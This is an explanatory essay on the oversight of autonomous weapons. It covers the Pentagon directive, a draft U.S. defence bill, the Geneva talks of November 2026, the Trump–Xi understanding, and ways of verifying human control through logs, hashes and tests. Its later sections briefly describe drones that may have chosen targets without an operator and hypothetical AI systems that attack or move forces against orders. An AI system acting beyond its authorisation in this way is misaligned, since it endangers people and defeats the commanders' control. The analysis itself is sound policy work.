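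An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The exemption for supervised weapons covers systems like Phalanx, the clearest closed loop in service.

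The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of a waiver, naming the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. A waiver expected to last three months could therefore run for three years without prompting new scrutiny.

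The directive binds the Pentagon's staff, but it is internal policy, and the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote. A law requires them only to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

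### The minimum that Congress might set

A law would be harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that turns "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a list of required features. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

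The list would not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that chose its own targets, checked the results and fired again could satisfy every item if an operator could stop it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its draft sets a minimum standard for building and supervising closed loops but does not ban them.

Other parts of the draft, which the committee reported as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would help outsiders discover failures. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of malfunctions, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational testing office would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill also calls for a report on how far the Pentagon has carried out its instruction on civilian harm.

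The draft prohibits the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting too. That omission matters if a president has ten minutes to choose from options that software has prepared. Parts of the text come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim as keeping authority over lethal force with people.

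The House draft comes closer to covering the campaign loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House committee's version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to planning software and identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. But it allows a year for the new policy, while the president allowed 90 days. The Senate draft doesn't address the waiver, so officials might still be able to set aside some of the directive's requirements in an emergency.

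One law already in force requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems against a common standard by January 2028, and it may cover some campaign software. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven would easily qualify, but a planning agent that 300 staff officers used to run a war might not.

The proposed minimum was still not law in December 2026. An 8 December text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), needed approval from both chambers and the president's signature. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the version that passes includes them.

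### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols restricting landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, a clear majority wanted to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

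These states argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law already governs autonomous weapons and any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that existing law applies, since an army may not bomb a hospital with any weapon. But the existing rules don't settle how much a person must understand about a weapon, how long it may search for targets without contact with an operator, or when retraining requires a new review. States could answer those questions in a treaty.

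Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament diplomacy, recounts the final night of bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By two in the morning, supporters had given up the promise of a binding protocol. They offered instead to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone from the text by half past three.

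Government experts will now spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether it should be legally binding only after the experts have a draft. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The wording probably matters less than either of them suggested, because Russia or the United States could have vetoed the finished treaty even under a mandate to "negotiate".

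Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and got both treaties quickly by leaving out the states that objected. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could still restrain its members and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the three states most able to build a closed campaign loop. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did with the landmine treaty.

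Even a binding protocol might not cover the campaign loop, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and an agent that only moves piloted drones is not an autonomous weapon.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

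These promises would limit states very differently. If people must be involved in every military decision, a state couldn't run a closed engagement loop, and the United States would have to switch off the automatic mode on Phalanx. If a person only has to be involved in launching a major operation, a president could order an air campaign and then let software choose every target until the war ended. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is involved.

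A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). No joint text is publicly known, and the detailed public account comes from one American official's television interview. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the commitment in writing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put their understanding in writing too.

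A state may gain by breaking a promise of restraint, and the promise lasts only if its rival would notice a breach. Bessent was therefore optimistic when he said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

### Why a rival can't easily check

An inspector can measure a missile's length, but the difference between a supervised weapon and a closed loop may be one software setting. That setting determines whether a drone that has found a target waits for a person to press a button before it attacks. The hardware is the same either way, and an army could change the setting on thousands of drones overnight. Just Security notes that only policy and doctrine keep some existing weapons semi-autonomous.

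Even after an attack, investigators can struggle to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target, because a drone's wreckage can't show whether someone triggered the strike. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that pursued retreating fighters in Libya's civil war without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

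A campaign loop leaves even less to inspect, because it may run on the same servers as ordinary planning software.

### What inspectors could check

Records are the most promising place to start. An army could log, for each strike, the software's recommendation, the evidence the officer saw, and the times at which the officer opened and approved the file. If one officer logged 1,440 approvals in an eight-hour shift, inspectors could see that the army had allowed about 20 seconds per target. They could read a random sample instead of the whole log. If 2% of strikes had no proper approval and the log showed it, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one strike in 1,000 lacked proper approval, the chance would be 14%.

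An army could rewrite its log after an embarrassing attack. To make such changes detectable, it could publish a cryptographic hash each day, which is a short code calculated from the whole log. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but changing a single entry would produce a different hash. Inspectors who later saw the log could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the entries since that day. They couldn't tell from the hash whether an entry was true when the army wrote it, but they could compare the number of logged strikes with the number of craters in satellite images.

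The same method could expose some learning loops. If a state agreed to publish a hash of every software version it released, a new hash every morning would suggest nightly retraining, while four a year would suggest a slower process with time for tests. Inspectors could pick a drone at random and check whether its software matched a published version. But they would have to trust that the drone's report of its software was accurate, and that nobody would install different software after they left.

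Tests have a similar weakness. Inspectors could cut a drone's link to its operator in front of a dummy target and see whether it attacked. If it did, they would know it could act alone, but if it didn't, they would learn only how it was set that day. Hardware can give better assurance. If current can reach the warhead only through a switch that responds to a separate radio signal, inspectors can examine the wiring instead of millions of lines of code. But the army couldn't use the drone whenever the enemy jammed that signal, and a computer could still send the signal in place of a person.

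Observers at military exercises can also sometimes detect a closed loop. If a battery repeatedly fires half a second after detecting a new target, no person can have approved each shot. A longer delay doesn't show that someone did, because software can wait thirty seconds before it fires. A state that wanted to hide its fastest mode would also avoid using it in front of observers. Exercises can therefore sometimes reveal that a state has broken a promise to have a person approve each shot, but they can't confirm that it is complying.

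Limiting the number of weapons reduces the number of mistakes, whatever software they run. If 5% of drones attack the wrong target, 200 drones make 10 mistakes and 10,000 make 500. Such a limit is easier to verify for large weapons, because satellites can count ships, bombers and missile silos but not small drones in a warehouse. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than a hundred attack drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and struck several airfields.

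How much a state will reveal depends on who is asking. Congress can demand classified logs from the Pentagon and question the officers who made them. Allies might exchange test results. A rival would learn from the logs which sensors work, what the software fails to recognise and how quickly staff respond, so even a government that is following the rules has good reason to keep them secret from rivals.

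Reporting incidents requires states to disclose much less. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Two states could make a similar promise about AI systems that attack or move forces against their orders. This might keep the other side from treating the mistake as the start of a war, though it would not prevent the mistake. But an aggressor could call a deliberate attack an accident. A state that had already published the hash of that day's log could support its account by revealing the part that covers the incident. Its rival would then see exactly how the software had failed, and might learn how to make it fail again.
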